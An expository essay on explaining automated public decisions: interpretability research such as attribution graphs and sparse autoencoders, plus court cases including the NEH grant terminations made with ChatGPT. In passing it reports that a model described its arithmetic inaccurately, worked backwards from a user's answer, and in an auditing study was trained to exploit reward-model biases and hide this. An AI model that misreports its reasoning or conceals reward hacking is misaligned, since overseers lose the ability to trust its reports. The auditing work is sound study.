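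A right of appeal helps only the people who use it. With 10,000 applications a year and the error rates from the test, the model would wrongly refuse about 300 people. If one in ten of them appealed and every appeal succeeded, about 270 would still go without care. Officials could find some of them by reopening a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed, and could also check whether the error rate had risen since the test. But a 10% sample would reach only about 27 of them.

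## The case for reading the network itself

Testing can show that about one refusal in 20 is wrong, but not why the model refused a particular person. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope to find the reason inside the network. Anyone who has the weights can record every number the network computes in reaching a decision, change one of them, and rerun the rest of the calculation, which nobody can do with an official's brain. If researchers learned to interpret those numbers, investigators could know more about a network's reasons than about a person's, and a ban on opaque models would no longer exclude large networks.

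Dario Amodei makes the best-known case for this research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He heads Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He compares the goal to an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of faults in a model. He also points out that lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage assessments where the law requires them to explain their decisions. Tools that could read the model would remove that obstacle without a change in the law. In April 2025 Amodei bet that such scans would work reliably, even on very advanced models, within five to ten years. Anthropic's target was to detect most model problems by 2027. The company also has a commercial interest, since it hopes interpretability will give it an advantage in industries that value explanations.

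Even Amodei doesn't want governments to require these scans yet, because the practice is too new for anyone to know what a law should demand. The argument fits best with rules that, like American credit law, set a standard of explanation and leave the choice of model open. Such rules would allow large networks as soon as someone could read them.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious way to read a network is to find out what each of its units, or neurons, responds to. In networks that process images, researchers found neurons that responded to wheels or to cars. Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers also found a few such neurons in language models, but that most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts.

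The likely explanation is superposition. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is a pattern across several neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Suppose two neurons represent three facts about a home-care applicant. A hospital stay produces activity of (1, 0), living alone produces (0, 1), and needing an interpreter produces (0.7, 0.7). Activity in the first neuron could mean either a hospital stay or a need for an interpreter, but the activity of both neurons together distinguishes the three facts, as long as only one of them applies. The code fails when an applicant has been in hospital and lives alone, because the combined activity is (1, 1), which looks like a strong signal for needing an interpreter. Real networks have thousands of neurons in each layer, so their patterns can overlap much less.

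### Splitting activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It translates the activity of one layer into a long list of candidate patterns, most of them switched off at any moment, and then rebuilds the activity from the few that are on. Researchers call these patterns features. (In feature attribution, by contrast, a feature is an input, such as the number of hospital stays.) Training minimises

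‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

where x is the layer's real activity and x̂ is the rebuilt version. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its size. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild the activity perfectly from features as jumbled as the neurons.

The penalty can also cause mistakes. In the two-neuron example, the autoencoder can rebuild (1, 1) from two features, hospital stay and living alone, or from a strong interpreter feature by itself. The penalty favours the single feature, even if the applicant needs no interpreter.

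Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

An autoencoder describes the activity at one point in the network, but not the calculation that leads to the next. A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, used a version in which each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. Its loss has the same two parts:

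Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · w · a)

The first sum compares each layer's real output, y, with the transcoder's version, ŷ. The second is a penalty summed over the features, where a is how active a feature is, w is the size of its output weights, and c is a constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so each clearly active feature adds about λ to the penalty however active it is, and the total is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

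The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was still about 22%.

### Tracing one output

Putting the transcoder in place of the original layers produces a replacement model. For any one prompt, researchers add error terms that make up the difference between the two models, then draw an attribution graph. This is a chart of the tokens, active features and error terms that led to one output token. The strength of the link from one feature to another is

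A = a × w

where a is the first feature's activity and w is the weight that connects the two on this prompt. A feature with an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 adds 2 to the next feature's input, and the links into a feature add up like entries in a points score. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so software removes the least important ones. The usual setting cuts the number of features and other nodes about tenfold and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group related features by hand.

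*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the simplest example, the model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

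The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". That would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

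Interventions partly answer Rudin's complaint that a surrogate may reach the right result for the wrong reason. The replacement model is also a kind of surrogate, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that it might work differently from the original even if it copied the original's activity perfectly. But unlike a decision tree that only imitates a network's outputs, it makes predictions about steps inside the original, which researchers can test with interventions.

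### What the tracing found

The medical example comes closest to a decision about a person. The researchers described a pregnant woman with severe abdominal pain, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, this suggestion came from features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders that other active features represented.

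Methods that work from outside the network would struggle to find such a step. Feature attribution can assign weight only to words in the file. A home-care file might never state the applicant's ethnicity, but a model could infer it from a name, a street and a request for an interpreter. That inference could then count against the applicant. Tracing could in principle find it.

Tracing can also contradict a model's description of its own method. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. When asked how, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, then adding the tens. The graph instead showed two parallel calculations. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the final digits to determine that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. Checking the answer could not have exposed the mismatch, because both methods give 95.

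Ameisen and colleagues also tested this account. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although the same logic would give 92. The account was therefore broadly right but incomplete.

A third case looks more like a tainted decision. The model had to multiply five by a cosine it could not compute directly, and the user had mentioned getting 4. The model wrote out a calculation with 0.8 as the cosine. The graph showed that this number came from dividing the user's 4 by 5, so the model had worked backwards from the user's answer. A caseworker's remark that an applicant "probably doesn't qualify" might shape a written assessment in the same way.

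These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues tested the method on a smaller research model. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts in a test that left out the easiest ones. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of real interventions, where 1 is perfect agreement. Predictions of an intervention's effects were fairly good one layer later, but the errors grew over later layers.

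Two gaps in the method matter particularly for the home-care case. The first concerns attention, the mechanism language models use to move information from one part of a text to another. The graphs trace what the model moved, but not why it attended to one place rather than another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to pick the year the Second World War ended from three lettered options, the graph showed only that the model had picked up the letter next to the right date, not how it had singled out that date. An authority that asked a model to choose between "A: award" and "B: refuse" might get an equally unhelpful graph.

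The graphs also show only active features, but the applicant's complaint is about a hospital stay that is missing from the file. Researchers can address this limitation by comparing two prompts that differ in the relevant fact. To do the same, the authority would have to run the corrected file too. It would then see whether the decision changed and wouldn't need the graph.

### Doubts about features

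Tracing depends on features that match concepts people care about. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on the practical task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained detectors on the internal activity of the model Gemma 2 as it processed 4,046 prompts, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some harmful prompts contained tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, and the test used tricks that were not in the training examples.

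Smith and colleagues compared the autoencoder detectors with a linear probe, a much simpler tool. A probe multiplies each number in a layer's activity by a weight learned from labelled examples, then adds up the results. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Detectors that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. Those with about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts.

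The researchers had expected the opposite, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less easily misled by quirks of the training data. They concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to be a "magic bullet", had similar doubts about transcoders, and made fundamental work on autoencoders a lower priority. They still found features useful for exploration. One feature that responded to question marks revealed that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a detector could have relied on question marks instead of recognising harm. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well.

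Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the DeepMind test was a poor measure of how useful features are, because even a perfect list of a network's concepts might not produce a better detector than a probe. Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable when someone wants to remove a known influence from a model but has no labelled examples that isolate it. Marks and colleagues had done this with a classifier that relied partly on gender to guess people's professions from short biographies. They found the features related to gender and removed them.

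This experiment comes closest of all of them to a search for a forbidden factor. However, simply deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, and Marks accepts that this is a reason to be less confident in the method on harder problems. Deleting words would be more difficult in a home-care file, where the clues to ethnicity could include a street, a diet or a relative's name.

### Networks trained to be readable

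OpenAI researchers have tried training networks to be easier to read from the start, which is closer to Rudin's advice. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on computer code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

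The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, software removed as much of the network as it could while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network of comparable ability.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another detects whether it is single or double. Later, an attention step finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The models could still do the tasks when the researchers froze everything outside the circuits at its average value, but performance collapsed when they disabled only the circuits.

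Researchers also predicted a mistake by reading a circuit. The circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested averages over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause errors. The model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. An authority that could predict its model's errors this way wouldn't have to wait for applicants to find them.

The method is not close to being usable for home-care decisions. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. Sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Gao and colleagues have early results with "bridges", which translate between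 a sparse network and an ordinary one so that the sparse network can help explain the ordinary one. This would again raise the problem of whether the sparse network works like the one it is used to explain.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how many of a network's weights people can understand one at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the passages where this changed the network's predictions, and had a language model write a short rule describing those passages. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply recovered at most 25%. They then repeated the test on ten new batches of text.

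| Network | Weights with a rule that passed on the original text | Weights with a rule that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on varied text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The figures cover only nonzero weights. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of these weights still have no reliable short description. In Pythia-70m, a network far smaller than any an authority would buy, almost none have one. The drop from 12% to 0.4% should also concern review bodies, because it shows that an explanation can fit the text it was written for and fail nearly everywhere else.

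### What a review body could use today

Suppose the home-care applicant suspects that the model counted their ethnicity against them. Experts could look for features that respond to ethnicity, suppress them and run the file again. If the probability of refusal fell from 70% to 40%, the applicant would have evidence that they couldn't get from reading the file. The authority's lawyers could reply that interventions often set features to unnatural strengths. For example, to make Claude 3.5 Haiku produce a synonym instead of an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal level. An effect produced at that strength doesn't prove that the features mattered at their normal level.

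If nothing changed, the model might still discriminate, because the experts might have missed some of the relevant features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Ethnicity could be split among many features in the same way. Tracing can therefore help prove discrimination but can't rule it out.

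Checking a stated reason is easier, though an official can do much of this checking by editing the file and rerunning the model, without looking inside the network. In the cosine example, Lindsey and colleagues similarly changed the answer the user had suggested, and the model's calculation changed to match. Tracing is most useful for deciding which edit to try. A graph might point to a caseworker's remark that nobody had suspected, and the official could then delete it and see whether the refusal stood.

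No method described here can fully account for a decision by a large model. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a faithful description would apparently need "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, too many for anyone to keep in mind. Each graph also covers only one token. If the model wrote a 300-token assessment before refusing, experts would have to decide which tokens mattered and trace each one.

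#### Access and cost

Tracing and internal interventions require the weights. Anthropic released software that lets anyone draw attribution graphs for popular open-weights models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). With a closed model, the review body would depend on the vendor's staff unless the contract gave outside experts access.

The computing needed is affordable for smaller models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for a model with nine billion weights would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. That would cost roughly $11,500 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The authority would have to pay this again for each new version of the model, and larger models would cost more.

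Labour is a bigger obstacle. Each of the far simpler circuits at OpenAI took an expert one day. If 300 people contested their home-care decisions, explaining them at that rate would take one expert more than a year. If Anthropic's success rate of about a quarter also applied, about 225 of those people would get no satisfactory explanation. That rate dates from March 2025, and newer tools may do better, but a home-care file is much longer than the prompts in Anthropic's main examples.

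#### Agreement and error rates

A court would also want to know whether independent experts would read the same graph the same way. Naming and grouping features takes judgment, and Lindsey and colleagues call their own diagrams "subjectively determined simplifications". Ameisen and colleagues made many labelling mistakes even with arithmetic, where they could check a feature against every possible sum. They labelled one feature as responding to sums ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Features for frailty or credibility would be harder to label, because there is no complete list of cases to check them against.

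A court can't tell from the published figures how often tracing would identify a factor that played no part in a decision, or miss one that did. The estimate of a quarter describes how often researchers felt they had learned something, and the correlation of 0.72 describes links between features in general. Lindsey and colleagues warn of "a very significant likelihood" that their method would miss important computations in a safety audit.

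Researchers could measure these errors by planting the fault themselves. Anthropic has trained a model to exploit known biases in the software that scored its answers, and to conceal this. For example, the software gave higher scores to poems that ended with an extra verse about the poem itself. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features linked to the biases, the probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%. They already knew what they were looking for, but Amodei describes an exercise in which teams had to find a planted fault without being told what it was. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Marks adds that searching the training data by meaning also worked well in that exercise, though an authority that buys a commercial model seldom has that data.

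The same design would work for home care. Researchers could train 100 versions of a model, 50 of them to penalise applicants from one ethnic group, and ask independent experts to identify the biased versions without telling them how many there were. The results would show a court how often the experts raised false alarms, missed biased versions and agreed with each other.

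## What courts and appeal bodies ask for

Courts have reviewed decisions made with software for years. In the leading cases, they looked for the rule behind a decision, the facts it rested on and a person accountable for it, and none of them needed an expert to examine the inside of a neural network. These requirements provide a standard for judging points scores, post-hoc explanations, test results and attribution graphs.

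### The humanities grants

In the first three days of April 2025, the US government ended more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven individual grant-holders sued. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled for them on 7 May 2026 in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

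Two young staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, had run the process. Neither had worked in government or reviewed humanities projects before. NEH's own staff had already rated how closely each grant related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and similar topics. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that NEH staff had marked "not applicable" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI in the prompt, and admitted not knowing how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor his colleague read the grant applications.

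ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibition, for an edition of the laws of ancient Rome, and for old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. Fox copied the explanations word for word into the spreadsheets the pair used to choose grants. NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written them. He asked DOGE to spare some grants, but the two staff members refused. DOGE then wrote the termination letters and sent them under McDonald's name. The letter McMahon reproduces does not mention DEI or ChatGPT, and says the recipients' grants no longer serve the agency's needs and priorities.

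Someone who had only that letter could not have discovered how DOGE chose the grants, and at first the court couldn't either. When American judges review an agency's decision, they are supposed to have the whole record, meaning everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. The government produced 27 documents, none of which gave the criteria for choosing grants, named the people who applied them or mentioned AI. In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to complete the record and allowed discovery, in which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents and questions its witnesses under oath. The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents, and the use of keyword searches and ChatGPT became known.

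McMahon found the terminations unlawful on three grounds:

- They violated the First Amendment, because DOGE ended grants over the viewpoints they seemed to express and over their association with the previous administration.
- They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to pick grants.
- DOGE had no legal authority over the grants, which Congress had entrusted to NEH's chair.

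The government argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", and that when officials adopt an AI system's classifications, they become the government's own. The government could not name any grant that Fox had saved after disagreeing with ChatGPT's explanation.

The spreadsheet contained the evidence of discrimination. Two of the grants funded discussions about war and military service. ChatGPT answered that the one aimed at veterans and other people in West Texas was not DEI, but that the one about Chinese American veterans was, because it recognised their contributions. One pair of answers proves little about a language model, and its explanations may not be faithful. But Fox defended such answers under oath, testifying that a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI because it focused on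 "a singular race". Since a human decision-maker had adopted the forbidden reason, it no longer mattered whether ChatGPT's explanation was faithful.

McMahon speculated that ChatGPT might have inferred that DOGE wanted excuses to cut grants and supplied them. The ruling did not depend on whether it had, which is a question about the network's internals. A grant with the DEI label was marked for termination whether or not the label made sense. The plaintiffs did not need all the human evidence either. Officials had used auto-deleting messages on Signal, a messaging app, and some of the plaintiffs asked the court to penalise the government for the loss. McMahon declined, partly because the emails, spreadsheets and depositions had already proved their case.

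The ruling does not forbid agencies from using ChatGPT. McMahon also declined to decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets federal courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions, so the ruling leaves open whether relying on an undefined prompt is arbitrary in itself.

The case was also easier than many future ones will be, because DOGE wrote its criterion into the prompt and ChatGPT gave a one-sentence explanation for each grant. If DOGE had instead asked a neutral question, such as which projects had the most scholarly merit, and the model had returned only scores, the spreadsheet would have shown a pattern in the results but no stated reason for it.

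Few people could repeat what the plaintiffs did. They had national organisations behind them and spent a year in court. When the court paused civil cases against federal agencies during a government shutdown, they had to ask for discovery to continue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. A home-care applicant appealing to a tribunal can seldom question officials under oath or search their emails, so the authority has to put the prompt, the file and the output in the record from the start.

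The government appealed on 6 July 2026 but must comply with the ruling in the meantime, according to the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that NEH had begun to restore grants by the end of June. The appeal court is considering the equal protection question, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, so the ruling on that question in particular may change.

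### The refused phone contract

European data protection law lets people ask for an explanation without first suing to get documents. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's credit standing too low. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had breached the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court enforcing this ruling was unsure what the agency should hand over, and asked the EU's Court of Justice.

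The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the agency must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025, the Court's press release on the case). The customer must be able to understand which of their personal data the agency used, and how. Handing over an algorithm does not meet this duty. The Court adds in its judgment that a detailed description of every step would not meet it either, because neither is concise and intelligible enough for the customer to use.

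The explanation must therefore be both true and clear. A points score can be explained this way in one short table. This is harder for a large neural network, because a complete account of its calculation is unreadable and a readable one may be false. Publishing the weights would be like handing over the algorithm, and providing an attribution graph with hundreds of nodes would come close to describing every step. Such a graph might help an expert who advises a judge, but it would not be an adequate explanation for the applicant.

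The Court said that an appropriate way to meet the duty could be to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, but it did not say this would always be enough. Such information is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. A single counterfactual shows little about the principles applied to the rest of the file.

A company that considers the information a trade secret must still give it to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a general ban on access to trade secrets. The vendor of a closed model might therefore have to show its files to a judge, even if the person never sees them.

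The right covers automated decisions by public bodies as well as companies, and it may still apply when an official signs the decision. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, cites the Court's 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if whoever receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

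Some national courts had asked for much less. According to Górski, an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only the weights that a system gives to different factors across all cases. Such averages can mislead, because a model might give income half the weight overall even though one applicant was refused mainly because of credit history. The Court of Justice insisted on an explanation of what the agency "actually applied" to the customer's own data, which is hard to reconcile with disclosing only averages.

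### Houston's teachers and Wisconsin's sentences

The Texas teachers whose lawsuit the AI Now Institute cited worked for Houston's school district, which bought a scoring system called EVAAS from the software company SAS. The system estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, compared with what statewide data would predict, and the district used low scores as a reason to end contracts. SAS kept the calculations secret, and the district did not check them.

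The teachers argued that losing their jobs over a number they could not verify would violate their constitutional right to due process. Their expert got limited access to the software but could not reproduce the scores. The district had also told teachers that it would not correct an individual score, because it would have to rerun the whole analysis at great expense and other teachers' scores might change. In May 2017 a federal magistrate judge allowed the due process claim to go to trial. The judge accepted that SAS could keep its secrets, but reasoned that the remedy might then be to stop the district from using secret algorithms to make decisions about teachers' jobs. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not independently verify.

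The teachers wanted to be able to check the calculation, which requires less than understanding the model. If an authority used an open-weights model and archived the model file, prompt and settings, an expert could repeat the calculation exactly, even if nobody could interpret the model. A closed model whose output varies with other customers' traffic would not allow this. So the Houston case supports a ban on secret or unrepeatable models more clearly than a ban on complex ones.

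Wisconsin's Supreme Court was more tolerant in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison had seen a report from COMPAS, the proprietary tool for forecasting reoffending. Loomis argued that secrecy kept anyone from checking the tool's accuracy, that it scored people by group statistics, and that it used gender. The court upheld the sentence. It noted that Loomis could check the answers and public records used in the assessment, and that the sentencing judge had given independent reasons, including the seriousness of the conduct.

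The court ruled, however, that a COMPAS score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that a judge who considers one must explain which other factors support the sentence. Reports containing scores must also warn judges, among other things, that the company does not disclose how it weighs the inputs and that some studies suggest the tool overstates the risk for minority defendants.

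In Górski's reading, the court accepted an unexplained system because there was a separate rationale for the decision. That reasoning holds only if the rationale was separate, and a warning label doesn't show whether a "high risk" score influenced the judge's view of the other facts. A home-care authority would likewise have a stronger defence if its official had written down reasons before seeing the model's answer.

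### Nitrogen and relief grants

In the Netherlands, officials decided on permits for farms and building projects using AERIUS, software that calculated how much nitrogen a project would deposit on protected nature areas. Environmental groups challenged permits for livestock farms and argued, among other things, that they could not check the calculations. In May 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, warned that such a system can be a "black box" to the people affected and put them at a disadvantage against the government in court. It required ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software in full, in good time and without waiting for a request. The Council postponed its decision on the permits until the EU's Court of Justice had answered questions about nature law, and in 2019 it struck down the wider nitrogen programme on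 nature-law grounds.

AERIUS was a simulation built on physical assumptions that people had chosen and could therefore publish, but nobody can list the assumptions contained in a neural network's weights. An authority using a language model could publish its prompt, eligibility policy and test results, but a court that took the Dutch standard literally might find that much of the basis for the decision was still undisclosed. The principle is not confined to environmental permits, since the Dutch Supreme Court applied a similar standard in 2018 to computerised valuations of homes for tax.

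South Africa's relief-grant case concerned rules that were easy to understand. Since the pandemic, the government has paid a small monthly grant to adults with almost no income. Applicants had to apply online, and software checked their details against official databases and bank records. Money entering an account could count as income even if it was a loan or a relative's help with food. Campaigners from #PayTheGrants and the Institute for Economic Justice argued that these rules wrongly excluded people in need, and that applicants who appealed could not submit new evidence. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria largely agreed, and ruled against the online-only procedure, the broad definition of income and the restriction on appeals as unlawful. The government's appeal is pending.

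Anyone could understand a rule that refuses the grant when deposits exceed a limit, so a ban on opaque models would not have affected the system. The applicants needed a definition of income that matched the purpose of the grant and a chance to prove that a deposit was not income. Likewise, the home-care applicant needs an appeal body that will accept proof of the second hospital stay, however the authority reached its decision.

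### When an official adopts a recommendation

English courts examine the official's own inquiries. The standard comes from a 1976 dispute between the education secretary and the borough of Tameside over plans to reorganise its schools. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. Judges now apply this test to public decision-makers generally, but usually intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient.

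When an official adopts a model's recommendation, the Tameside duty concerns what the official knew and did. A court could ask whether the official read the file, knew what the model had been tested for, and followed up obvious gaps. If the caseworker's note read "back from hospital again" and the file listed only one stay, a reasonable official would probably have checked. An official who knew only that the model recommended refusal would struggle to show any inquiry. The official needs some reason to trust the recommendation on the question at hand, but does not need to understand the model's weights, just as a minister may rely on an engineer's report without being able to redo the calculations.

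In *Bridges*, a 2020 ruling on live facial recognition by South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal applied a related duty, which requires British public bodies to have due regard to equality when they carry out their functions. The police had not established whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer would not release details of its training data for commercial reasons. The court held that this secrecy might be understandable but did not excuse the police from their own duty. They had acted unlawfully by not doing enough to find out whether the software was biased, although the court did not find that it was. A proper independent test could have helped them meet the duty without anyone interpreting the network.

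The Tameside duty is weakest where no official takes part in the decision, because a court can then examine only the inquiries made by the people who chose the system. Article 22C of the UK GDPR provides separate safeguards for those decisions.

### Causes and justifications

In these cases, a reason can be a cause, meaning whatever produced the decision, or a justification, meaning the facts and rules that show why the decision is right. A points score can be both, as when seven points produced the home-care refusal and also justify it under a rule that requires eight. A human official's written reason may justify a decision without being what led to it.

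Górski argues that the law mainly needs justifications, which technical explanations don't provide. Nobody expects a judge to disclose which neurons fired during a trial, but explanation software often gives that kind of detail about a machine. In earlier studies by Górski and others, lawyers saw texts in which the passages that most influenced a model's output were highlighted. They were unsure what to make of the highlights, because they were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument. Górski therefore calls for "justifiable AI". For example, a bank that refuses credit should set out the facts of the case and the applicable legal and contractual rules, and connect them by an argument that the customer and a supervisor can follow.

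A Polish judge who needs specialist knowledge asks an expert, but is not bound by the opinion and cannot justify a judgment merely by citing the expert's conclusion. Górski thinks the same should apply to a bank using a credit score. A home-care authority could meet this standard with any model, provided an official could show from the policy and the file why the applicant did not qualify. Otherwise the refusal would be overturned, regardless of how the model worked.

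This is persuasive where the rules settle the case, but less so where the policy leaves room for judgment. Suppose the test is whether an applicant "can manage safely at home". An official could write a respectable case for either an award or a refusal from the same file. If a model makes the decision and an official then writes a justification to fit, every justification may be sound without explaining why one applicant got help and a similar one did not.

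A justification can also hide a forbidden cause. The NEH termination letters cited the agency's needs and priorities, which may sound like a legitimate basis for ending a grant. The plaintiffs won because the documents revealed the real basis. American law requires the justification to be genuine. A court judges an agency by the reasons it relied on at the time and will not accept better ones devised later. McMahon cites the Supreme Court's 2019 census ruling, in which the justices rejected a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question.

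That requirement is hard to apply to a model. When an official makes a decision, a court can compare the stated reason with emails and testimony. But if the official signs off on a model's decision, the written justification may give a reason that the official sincerely believes but that played no part in the model's output. An authority can avoid this problem by having the official decide afresh, so that the official's own reasons produce the decision.

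### Six things reviewers need

Taken together, the cases suggest that a review body needs six things. No single court has demanded all of them.

| Need | In the home-care case | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| The rule applied | The eligibility policy, and the prompt or points table | AERIUS; Dun & Bradstreet; NEH record order |
| The facts used | The file, including the single hospital stay | Dun & Bradstreet; South Africa; *Loomis* |
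| The link between them | Why those facts led to refusal under that rule | Dun & Bradstreet; Houston |
| Absence of forbidden factors | Evidence that ethnicity did not count against the applicant | NEH ruling; *Bridges* |
| A record made at the time | The archived input, output, model version and settings | NEH record order |
| Someone answerable | A named official who adopts the decision | NEH ruling; *Loomis*; Tameside |

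Whatever model it uses, an authority can supply the facts, the record and an official who answers for the decision, if it keeps good files and gives that official time to read them. Failures on these points caused much of the trouble in the NEH and South African cases, and a simpler model would not have prevented them.

A points table is the rule an authority applies, but a prompt containing the eligibility policy is an instruction that the model may not follow consistently. The NEH prompt is an extreme example, since even its author did not know how ChatGPT interpreted its key term. An authority that discloses its prompt has disclosed only the rule it intended to apply. It also needs test results to show how closely the model follows that rule.

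A model's complexity matters most for the link and for forbidden factors. A points score shows the link and every input, whereas an authority that uses an opaque model has to infer the link and can rarely prove that a forbidden factor had no effect.

Legal systems differ in how much of this they demand and who has to ask. The GDPR gives the individual a right to an explanation, while Dutch administrative courts expect the government to publish its assumptions unprompted. American claimants often have to find a constitutional or statutory claim and then litigate to get the record. English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, although fairness or a particular statute often requires them, so claimants may have to rely mainly on the Tameside duty. The courts also treat trade secrets differently. The Houston judge would have overturned the district's policy but let the vendor keep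 its secret, the EU's Court of Justice requires disclosure to a judge or regulator, and Wisconsin's court accepted the secrecy but required a warning.

US and EU discrimination laws also differ. A claim under the US Constitution normally requires proof of a discriminatory purpose, not just unequal results. EU equality law also covers neutral-looking rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. A European applicant might therefore win with statistics on refusals, while an American bringing a constitutional claim would have to show why the authority, or perhaps its model, treated the group differently.

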